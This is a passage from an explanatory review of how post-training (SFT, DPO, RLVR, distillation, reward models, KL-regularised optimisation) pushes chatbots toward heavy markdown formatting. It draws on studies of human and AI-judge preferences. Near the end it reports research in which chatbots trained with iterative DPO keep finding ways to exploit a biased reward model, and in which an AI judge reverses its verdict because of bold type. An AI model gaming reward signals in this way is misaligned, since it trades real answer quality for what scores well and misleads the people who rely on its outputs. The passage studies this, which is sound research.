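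The examples in a prompt had a similar effect. Llama used a river metaphor 82% of the time after three familiar metaphors, but only 27% after three less conventional ones. A base model has evidently learned several ways of writing, and which one it uses depends on the context. SFT could work partly by making the assistant's style the default, along with any formatting that accompanies it. To test whether this applies to formatting, researchers could count the headers and bullets that base models produce after the same cheerful opening.

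### What preference optimisation adds

Other evidence suggests that content narrows after SFT. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared stages of Zephyr, a chatbot built on the base model Mistral 7B. At each stage, Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers whose spelling overlapped heavily. All ten answers fell into one group for 0.0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO rather than SFT.

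Those percentages represent zero, three and eight questions, so the SFT and DPO results differ by only five questions. In Tülu 3, the rate was zero for the base model and after SFT, and 0.5%, or one question, after DPO and RLVR. Liu's measurements of entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, are better evidence. Zephyr's entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during SFT and then to 0.776 during DPO, a drop more than twice as large.

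Fortier's team and Liu can both be right, because their measures respond to different amounts of narrowing. Ten answers can become much more alike in meaning without becoming similar enough in spelling to form a single group. An early loss of variety would raise Fortier's similarity scores while barely changing Liu's rate. Neither result is about layout. Liu mainly studied how sameness affects estimates of a model's uncertainty, and tested answers limited to between 40 and 200 tokens, which leaves little room for headed sections.

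The size of the effect also depends on the model. In Liu's tests, the single-cluster rate was 28.5% for the finished Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base version. It was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. These differences suggest that a developer's particular training recipe matters more than whether it includes a DPO stage.

#### The same stages with different data

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this idea by following three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, all from the same base model. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data. The RL-Zero models received only reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries,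 code, maths and stories, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning after removing any written-out reasoning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came during SFT, while a substantial part of Instruct's came during DPO, though both versions finished at about the same level. Which training stage seems responsible therefore depends on which version is studied.

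Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to who wrote the examples. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from just two models, while Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT, and its own SFT restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost, so fine-tuning can increase a model's variety as well as reduce it.

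The design doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's training includes everything Think learned during SFT, and the two versions had different preference pairs. But automatic checking of answers is unlikely to explain most of the loss, since the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. One exception was a set of school maths problems, where RLVR removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct, probably because the check kept rewarding the one usual way to solve them.

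Users didn't need all of the lost variety, because some of it came from base models making different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a programming test. In creative writing, the finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, even though their stories had become much more alike.

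In the stories, Think's variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so it told similar stories in more varied language. RLVR then made the wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, although for Think it slightly widened the range of meaning. Because meaning and wording can change in opposite directions, a measurement of content cannot show when a habit of form appeared, even within one model.

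#### Style in fiction

One study, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), does follow form from the base model onwards, but in fiction rather than chat. It had the four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue the openings of human stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a free self-publishing site. The study measured how evenly each continuation moved from topic to topic. Human writers tend to stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump, so the size of their steps varies.

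For the *New Yorker* stories, the variation in step size was 8.0% below the human level in the base model, 15.1% below after SFT and 22.2% below by the end of post-training. Emotional intensity fell too, as neutral sentences replaced conflict and surprise. By the final checkpoint, the differences in style between the three sources were more than 90% smaller than in the human writing, so the model continued literary and amateur stories in nearly the same style.

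This narrowing built up over several stages, and the base model already showed some of it. The step from base model to SFT is hard to interpret because the prompt also changed. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later checkpoints received an instruction inside a chat template, the fixed text that surrounds and marks a user's message. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which such templates alone reduced variety.

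#### Formatting after SFT

Some evidence suggests that formatting also increases in the training stages after SFT. Fortier and colleagues noticed more bold type in their sample answers after RLVR, although the ideas had hardly changed since SFT. Lambert's pair of Tülu 3 answers showed a similar change after DPO. Both observations come from examples rather than counts.

The increase in bold type after RLVR is surprising, because bold type doesn't affect whether a maths answer passes an automatic check. It may have come from DPO, since the final checkpoint also retains what the model learned at that stage. It may also have come from automatic checks that do reward layout. A program can easily verify instructions such as a required number of bullet points, so developers can train a model to follow them, and one of the RL-Zero models was trained specifically on following instructions. Such training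 might lead a model to format answers even when nobody asks it to, though none of these studies tested that.

### How one company's style reaches another's chatbot

The strong effect of SFT data matters because so much of it comes from other companies' models. For example, Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think version of OLMo 3 learned from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek-R1. The examples for the Instruct version included answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. GPT models also judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, and so influenced which answers it learned to favour.

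Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers usually do it to pass on a skill, such as solving equations or calling tools, but the student also picks up the layout of the teacher's answers. Filtering out wrong solutions doesn't prevent this. A company's model can therefore pick up the layout of a rival's model without anyone at the company choosing it.

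The clearest evidence that distillation transfers writing habits is still Sun and colleagues' experiment with two base models fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Their classifier used wording as well as layout, so the result doesn't show how much of what transferred was formatting.

Commercial developers rarely use identical data, which may be why their chatbots use the same formatting elements at different rates. Tülu 3 was trained partly on outputs from GPT-4o and OLMo 3 partly on outputs from other GPT models, yet Qiu and colleagues found marked differences in layout between them after SFT. Each developer combines several teacher models, filters their answers, and then trains on its own preference data. Overlapping teachers would give the chatbots the same elements, while the mixture would determine how often each chatbot uses them. This explanation fits both the similarities and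 the differences, but nobody has tested it by varying the teachers and counting the headers.

The effects of copying can also compound over generations of models. Fortier and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that student models inherit and amplify their teachers' lack of variety, and that models trained repeatedly on model output gradually lose the rarer kinds of text. Those rarer kinds would include plain prose if most of a teacher's answers have bullets.

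Old chatbot answers may even reach new models through pretraining, because people post them on the web. Fortier and colleagues found that the Qwen3 base model needed less prompting than the other two to produce uniform metaphors, and they suggest that it may have seen more chatbot-like text in pretraining. Such text may also explain one of Mahapatra's findings. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, used "delve into", which became notorious as a mark of ChatGPT's writing, about 178 times as often as the text in The Pile, a 2020 collection that predates ChatGPT. Other explanations are possible, including the narrow range of prompts, but if chatbot text is the cause, some of the formatting in newer base models also comes from the post-training of older chatbots.

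## Do human raters, reward models and AI judges favour formatted answers?

Preference training can make a layout more common only if the people or models comparing the answers favour it. A chatbot's heavy formatting could reflect people's real taste or a reward model that overstates that taste in its scores, so researchers have to test people and models separately, ideally on the same answers.

### Lists and bold type in preference data

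The easiest evidence to collect is a count of formatting in winning and losing answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for several preference datasets. Chatbot Arena users supplied the human votes, while GPT-4 judged the answers in AlpacaEval and in UltraFeedback, a widely used training set.

| Dataset | Judged by | Lists: winners | Lists: losers | Bold: winners | Bold: losers |
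|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 38.84% | 31.67% | 7.61% | 4.54% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.73% | 49.96% | 42.76% | 16.78% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.52% | 27.88% | 3.15% | 2.62% |

Winning answers contained more lists and more bold type than losing ones in all three datasets. The AlpacaEval figures depend somewhat on which comparisons are included. The 2024 preprint of *From Lists to Emojis* used about 208,000 comparisons, while the published version used 170,000. In the preprint, lists appeared in 57.16% of winning answers and 42.99% of losing ones, and bold type appeared in 32.13% of winning answers and 9.27% of losing ones.

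Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically prefers these features more strongly than people do. The figures for bold type fit that conclusion, but those for lists are less clear. In the published version, winning answers were 1.23 times as likely as losing ones to contain a list when people voted, and 1.24 times as likely when GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval. The datasets also contain different questions and answers from different models, so these differences, rather than the judge, could explain a gap between two rows of the table.

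None of these gaps shows that answers won because of their formatting. If voters cared only about accuracy, and the more accurate models also used more lists, winning answers would still contain more lists. Length could also explain the gaps, because longer answers have more room for lists. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160 in the Arena data, and the averages in AlpacaEval were 325 and 239.

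The AlpacaEval gap is also harder to interpret because one answer in every comparison comes from GPT-4 and the other from one of 258 models under test. Whenever a weaker model loses, GPT-4's layout counts as a winner's layout, so the gap partly measures how GPT-4 formats its answers.

The UltraFeedback results hint that the wording of the task matters. GPT-4 scored each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided the winner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these criteria reduced the influence of layout. The gap for bold type was only half a percentage point, but the gap for lists was nearly as large as in the Arena votes.

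Newer data from paid annotators show a stronger association. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed 30,847 judgments by 227 people in MultiPref, a public dataset. When only one of two answers contained markdown, that answer won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.98). Answers at least one and a half times as long as their rivals did about as well (log-odds of 0.99). Many formatted answers are probably also the longer ones, so these counts can't separate a preference for formatting from one for length.

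### Two versions of the same answer

Adjusting statistically for length, as Arena's style control does, removes part of this confusion. Researchers can get stronger evidence of cause by rewriting a response so that only one feature changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. By structure they mainly meant lists. One of their sample pairs turns a sentence naming three benefits of exercise into a numbered list of the same three.

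To test the effect of structure, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then rewrite each answer to be more structured without changing anything else. A rewrite can also change the text by accident, for instance by smoothing the wording, and a reward model might respond to that. So GPT-4o also rewrote each structured version as a new plain one, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because both versions had been rewritten, many of the side effects of rewriting should cancel out.

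Four reward models scored each pair, and three crowd workers said which answer they preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the feature gets the higher score.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of the human raters pick different answers.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. Suppose people and the reward model each favour the structured answer in nine pairs out of ten, but make their one exception on different pairs. They then disagree on two pairs out of ten, so miscalibration is 20%.

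The reward models gave the structured answer the higher score in 89.5% of pairs, the same rate as the human majority. Miscalibration was 12.6%, the lowest of the five features. In this test, the reward models favoured length and jargon more than people did. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%.

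The reward models and the human majority agreed mostly because both nearly always chose structure, so their agreement is weak evidence that a reward model can recognise the questions that suit prose. If each side had favoured structure in 89.5% of pairs, independently of the other, they would have disagreed on about 19% of pairs. They actually disagreed on 12.6%, which is only moderately better.

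The study may also overstate how much people care about layout in ordinary use. Its raters had all passed a screening test for AI work and were told to pay close attention to both content and formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger link between structure and human choice in the rewritten pairs than in a sample of reward-model training data. They suggest that raters notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

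The paper also prints the same prompt for making a structured answer plainer as it does for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, since a flattery prompt would have left the lists in place and given raters little reason to choose one version so consistently. But it means other researchers can't check exactly how GPT-4o produced the plain answers.

### AI judges and human readers

A similar experiment with AI judges suggested something different about human taste. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five AI judges each compared every pair in both orders, so any preference for the first answer would cancel out. They could declare a tie, which Soumik considered the correct verdict.

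The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40. GPT-4o was almost neutral at 0.10. The scores varied a great deal by topic:

| Topic | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | Claude | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
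| Maths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

Claude chose markdown every time for maths and factual questions, but had no overall preference in creative writing. This could mean that the judges recognise where structure helps, as Soumik accepts. Each result is based on only ten questions, each judged in two orders, so small differences between topics mean little.

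To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each compared the same 30 pairs. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, or 57% overall. On those pairs, Gemini Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference because it declared several ties, while the two people declared none. When Llama picked a winner, it chose markdown about 22 times and prose once.

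Soumik concludes that four of the five judges are biased relative to people, but the human evidence is very weak. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. One of them designed the experiment and could see which answer was formatted. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who chose the first answer in every pair. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points, and even that assumes the 60 verdicts are independent, although they came from just two people.

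#### Why the two studies disagree

The models behaved similarly in both studies. Bharadwaj's reward models favoured structure in about 90% of pairs, which is within the range of Soumik's four biased judges. The human results differed, at about 90% in one study and 57% in the other.

Part of the difference arises because Bharadwaj and colleagues reported the majority vote of three raters, while Soumik reported individual choices. A majority vote exaggerates a shared leaning. If each of three people independently picks the structured answer 80% of the time, the majority will pick it about 90% of the time. The published agreement rate suggests that this happened in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. After they removed ties and evenly split votes, 95 pairs remained, and the raters were unanimous on only about 40 of them. If the majority favoured structure in 89.5% of the 95 pairs, then between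 70% and 77% of the individual votes did. The upper end of Soumik's margin of error is 70%, so the two ranges nearly meet.

The materials may explain the rest. Bharadwaj's raters saw answers to short questions from a chat site, whereas a fifth of Soumik's full set of questions asked for creative writing, where markdown helps least. The studies also used different models to produce the versions, and asking for a "more structured" answer isn't quite the same as asking for "markdown instead of prose". Presentation may also have played a part, since Soumik's annotators saw rendered headers and bold type, while a language model reads the hash signs and asterisks.

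A decisive test would show ordinary chatbot users, reward models and AI judges the same pairs of answers, identical in wording but different in formatting. The questions would have to include many that people normally answer in prose. The test would need hundreds of readers, given instructions that don't mention formatting, and both people and models would need to be able to choose a tie. The researchers would also have to report individual votes and the size of each score difference, since a majority verdict alone doesn't show how close the choice was. Until someone runs such a test, the best estimate is that people moderately prefer structure in answers to short factual questions, and that many AI judges prefer it more consistently than individual readers do.

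### How reward models differ

The four reward models in Bharadwaj's study all learned from the same preference data, so their results may not apply to others. Zhang and colleagues tested a more varied group. They collected chatbot answers that contained one kind of formatting, removed it, and measured how often the formatted original beat the stripped version. Each test used 200 pairs, and a tie counted as half a win, so a model with no preference would score about 50%.

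| Model | How it compares answers | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | General AI judge | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | Specialised AI judge | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| Pairwise-model | Reads both answers together | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| ArmoRM | Combines scores for several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX | Standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | FsfairX with further training against other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% |
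| Zephyr | Chatbot trained with DPO | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Zephyr has no separate reward model, so Zhang and colleagues scored an answer by how much DPO had increased Zephyr's probability of producing it.

The results for bold type are the most convincing, because removing the asterisks doesn't change the words. Six of the seven models usually favoured the bold version. Bold type alone may be enough to decide a comparison. In one AlpacaEval case, two chatbots had to sort a headline about a Banksy exhibition into a news category. Both answered "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 chose the answer in bold.

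Lists are harder to remove cleanly because their short, parallel items may read awkwardly without bullets or numbers. A judge could reasonably mark down the stripped version for that awkwardness. Soumik's method avoids this problem by having a model write proper prose for the comparison.

The percentages for lists also hide many ties. GPT-4 Turbo rated 53% of the list pairs equal, preferred the list in 44.5% and preferred the version without it in only 2.5%. With ties counted as half a win, that gives lists a win rate of 71%, slightly below the 75.8% in the main table. For Zephyr, the paper reports 50% for lists in one table and 82% in another, so Zephyr's neutrality on lists is doubtful.

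Formatting can also outweigh differences in content. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers that both correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow. It preferred the more rigorous answer, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold type to it. They give two such examples but do not report how often these reversals happen.

No people judged the stripped pairs, so these tests can't show that the models exaggerate human taste. They do show that reward models don't inevitably favour formatting. ArmoRM was neutral on lists but almost always favoured bold type. Additional training weakened OffsetBias-RM's preference for bold type but strengthened its preference for lists.

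### How a reward model learns to favour lists

To find out where the reward models' preference for structured answers comes from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork dataset, on which all four of their models had been trained. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. They attribute this preference to human annotators, but people labelled only a small part of the dataset.

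Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of the labels for each of its 81,973 pairs:

| Source of labels | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 59,539 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10.4% |
| People | 13,930 | 17.0% |

Only 7,221 of the human-labelled pairs, about 9% of the total, rest on human ratings of how helpful an answer was. For the other 6,709, human labels recorded whether a request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Liu and colleagues then applied a rule that preferred refusals for harmful requests and compliant answers for harmless ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, so its exact proportions may differ, but the 65.5% figure comes mainly from machine-labelled data.

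For each question in the ArmoRM-labelled data, one model wrote five answers, and the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the winner and loser. ArmoRM was neutral on lists in Zhang's test, so structured answers probably didn't win because of the lists themselves. They may have had better content, or bold type, which ArmoRM did favour. Nearly half of the ArmoRM-labelled pairs are maths problems, where a good solution often has numbered steps.

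A reward model can learn to favour lists in any of these cases. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model fits its training labels using an easy feature that tends to accompany the quality its developers wanted. Detecting a bullet point is much easier than judging whether a proof is correct. Suppose the reward model can't assess the content of some pairs, but the winning answer has bullets more often than the losing one. A small bonus for bullets then lowers the average training loss on those pairs, even though it raises the loss on the ones where the bulleted answer lost.

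The Bradley-Terry formula shows how large such a bonus could become. Suppose the only difference a reward model can detect between two answers is that one has a list, and that answers with lists win 65.5% of the time. The loss is lowest when the list adds ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64, to the score. The model's predicted win rate then matches the labels. But when the content is equally good, the answer with the list always scores higher, so a measure that records only the winner would show a 100% preference for lists. A preference of about two to one in the training data can therefore produce a skew close to the 89.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, although their results don't prove that it arose this way.

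#### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to teach a reward model to use formatting as a shortcut. They began with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those containing the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with a list or bold type beat the same answer without it. After training a reward model on each mixture, they repeated their test with stripped answers.

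| Share of added pairs | Win rate for lists | Win rate for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

Adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Most of that increase came from the first 100 or so pairs. These pairs are unusually effective because the two answers in each differ only in layout. Learning about accuracy or helpfulness can't reduce the loss on them, so training has to raise the score for the list.

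The experiment made the shortcut especially easy to learn. The researchers had removed all other examples of the format, so lists never lost in the training data. The test pairs also came from the same process as the added ones. In real preference data, formatted answers win and lose, often for reasons unrelated to their format, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from very little evidence, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

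Removing formatted answers from the preference data may not make a reward model neutral. The reward model trained without any bold type still favoured bold answers 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a significant remaining bias, though with 200 pairs it is only just distinguishable from chance. If the bias is real, it may come from the starting model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 that already used bold type and lists heavily.

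A reward model can strongly prefer bold type when its ordinary training data favours it only slightly, but this doesn't always happen. In the earlier test, FsfairX favoured bold answers 95.5% of the time, although bold type appeared in 2.40% of the preferred answers in its training data and 1.74% of the rejected ones. Zephyr was trained on data with a similar imbalance, 3.15% against 2.62%, but favoured bold answers only 37.5% of the time. Counting the formatting in the training pairs is therefore not enough to predict what a reward model will prefer. The starting model, the training method and other differences between the preferred and rejected answers must matter too.

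### Familiar text and shared biases

People may also favour the house style because it is familiar, whether or not they like bullets as such. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) draw on cognitive psychology to propose that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They report finding this bias in preference datasets and argue that it helps explain why chatbots' answers lose variety during post-training.

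Researchers can test for familiarity separately from quality by using a base model's probability for an answer to measure how typical its text is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that annotators tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Collecting more votes does not remove such a bias, and a reward model that estimated annotators' preferences perfectly would still favour conventional answers.

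This could make the house style self-reinforcing. As people read more chatbot answers, headed sections and bold labels become familiar, and annotators may come to expect them in a proper answer. But the evidence is about typical text in general, and nobody has shown that markdown makes an answer more typical in this sense. Readers who see the same layout every day might just as well tire of it. Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who rarely use chatbots would help to distinguish these possibilities.

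Votes alone can't settle whether a preference that all annotators share is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator k has a personal bias θₖ towards formatted answers. The chance that annotator k prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ(A) − δ(B))),

where r is the quality of an answer, and δ is 1 if the answer is formatted and 0 if it is not.

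Suppose annotators choose the house-style version of the two answers about leftovers 73% of the time. One explanation is that both answers have a quality of 1 and every annotator has a bias of 1 towards formatting. Another is that formatting makes the answer more useful, raising its quality to 2, and nobody is biased. The difference inside σ is 1 in both cases, so the votes would be the same. In general, adding a constant to the quality of all formatted answers and subtracting it from every annotator's bias doesn't change any prediction.

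Votes can show differences between annotators if enough of them judge the same mixed pairs. If one person chooses the formatted answer 73% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, the first person's preference for formatting is 1 higher on this scale. That difference could mean that the first person is biased or that the second undervalues a helpful layout.

Controlled rewrites can show that people chose an answer because of its list, but not whether the list made the answer easier to use. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, but it is hard to say who is unbiased about layout. A more practical study could measure how quickly and accurately readers find what they need in each version, rather than which version they prefer.

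## Why does a mild preference become a near-constant habit?

Structured answers beat unstructured ones by about two to one in the Skywork preference data, but a finished chatbot can be far more one-sided. In the 2024 preprint of *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues measured formatting in answers from models that ranked highly on AlpacaEval. Google's Gemma 2 9B used bold type in 86.9% of its answers, and a version with further preference training used it in 96.4%. A reward model that exaggerates people's preferences could account for some of this, but optimisation can turn a majority preference into a near-universal habit even when the reward model is accurate.

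### How optimisation magnifies a preference

Developers who use reinforcement learning want high rewards, but they also want the model to stay close to its starting point, because a model that learns too much from one reward gets worse elsewhere. They combine the two aims in a single objective:

maximise E[r(y)] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of π's answers. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the answers π writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under π than under π₀, and it is 0 if the two models are identical. The coefficient η sets how strongly the penalty counts, so a small η lets the model change a lot. According to Lambert, most implementations use this penalty as of 2026.

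The objective has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to analyse flattery:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/η) / Z

The ideal model, π*, multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/η), and Z rescales the results to add up to 1. The objective can then be written as a constant minus η times the KL divergence between π and π*, so it is highest when π equals π*.

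Suppose that formatting earns a fixed bonus b on top of whatever the content earns. Suppose also that, for a given question, the starting model's formatted and plain answers have equally good content. The content then cancels out, leaving

odds of a formatted answer after training = odds before training × e^(b/η).

A reward model that accurately reproduces a 65.5% preference for lists gives them a bonus of about 0.64. If the starting model formats 40% of its answers, the odds of formatting are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. With η = 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.9, and the model formats 56% of its answers. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 to the tenth power, or about 600, and the model formats more than 99%.

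| Formatted answers before training | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 16% | 97% |
| 40% | 56% | 71% | 99.8% |

The penalty does little to prevent this because it is small compared with the gain in reward. Going from 40% to 99.8% raises the average reward by about 0.38. The KL divergence for that move is about 0.90, so the penalty is 0.09 when η is 0.1. When η is 1, the penalty is 0.90, so the model stops much earlier.

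*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set the coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1, and proves that DPO has the same optimum. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and a model trained with a coefficient of 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Training can also amplify a much weaker preference. If a model opened half its answers with "Certainly!" and 52% of raters preferred that opening, the optimal model at a coefficient of 0.01 would use it in 99.97% of answers.

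Researchers disagree about which half of the objective is responsible. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because one coefficient controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the starting model's. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The second explanation seems more accurate for layout, because without any penalty the optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The penalty reduces this effect, but not by much at the usual settings.

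Near-universal formatting can be reasonable. If 65.5% of readers want a list for some question and the chatbot can't tell who is asking, always giving a list pleases 65.5% of them, while giving one 65.5% of the time pleases only about 55%. Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can help when disagreement is mostly noise, and cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the dataset they used. But readers who consistently prefer prose lose out.

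Real training departs from the formula in several ways. The formula assumes a perfect optimiser that reaches its end point and a network that can represent any mixture of answers, but developers stop after a limited number of steps. It also treats the bonus as fixed, though the bonus for bullets is presumably smaller in a condolence letter than in a recipe. The effect of η depends on the size of the rewards, which some methods rescale during training, so the same coefficient can be strict in one system and lax in another. Some departures could make the answers even more uniform. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small coefficient causes collapse when the network can't represent the ideal distribution.

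### How far real models move

Zhang and colleagues used the reward models from their planted-pairs experiment to test how a biased reward model affects a chatbot. The reward model trained on planted pairs for both bold type and lists scored the bold version higher in 83% of pairs that differed only in bold, and the list version higher in 80% of pairs that differed only in lists.

The first experiment used best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers to the same prompt. The answers came from Llama 3 8B, which had already been trained as an assistant. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold type went from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares rose with all four reward models tested, including one trained without any formatted answers.

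These are modest changes. If the reward model had rewarded only bold type, and every answer had had the same 42.8% chance of containing it, picking the best of eight answers would have produced bold type 99% of the time. One reason the actual changes were smaller is that content also affects the score, so a small bonus for layout doesn't change which answer wins when one is much better than the rest.

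Another reason is that the reward model can only favour layouts that appear among the chatbot's answers. Shapira and colleagues show that, for any behaviour, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting rate on that prompt. The product is zero if the model always or never does it. Qiu and colleagues' figures for repeated answers showed that chatbots tend to be consistent in this way. If Llama 3 is similar, its 42.8% average comes mostly from some prompts that nearly always get bold type and others that hardly ever do, leaving few prompts where the reward model can change the rate much.

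Training can have a larger effect because it changes the chatbot itself. Zhang and colleagues started with an SFT-only version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold, and trained it against the doubly biased reward model in three ways. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds and drew new answers from the updated model each time. In PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the model's own answers are scored throughout training. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how much each method multiplied the odds.

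| Model | Bold | Lists | Odds of bold | Odds of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.37% | 26.96% | | |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | × 12 | × 2.2 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | × 79 | × 2.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | × 99 | × 3.4 |

Iterative DPO increased both features the most. After its first round, which used 20,000 prompts, the model was about as biased as the one trained with offline DPO on all 60,000, so the extra data mattered less than the new answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that repeatedly sampling from the current model keeps turning up ways to exploit the reward model.

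Each round of training probably gives the next one more bold answers to learn from. If 0.37% of answers contain bold type and those answers are spread evenly, fewer than 2% of prompts have even one bold answer among their five, so offline DPO has hardly any comparisons that show bold type is rewarded. Once the rate reaches 4.2%, about 19% of prompts have at least one, and the next round has ten times as many useful comparisons. The researchers also reset the reference model at each round, so the KL penalty measured distance from the latest version rather than the original. In the ideal case, three such rounds would multiply the odds of bold type by e^(b/η) three times, the same as a single round with a third of the KL coefficient.

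Even so, the odds of a list rose by a factor of 3.4 at most, compared with about 600 in the toy case with η = 0.1. Limited training and the small number of prompts with mixed layouts probably explain much of the shortfall. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, and a change averaged over thousands of prompts looks smaller when many already had a chance of a list near 0% or 100%.

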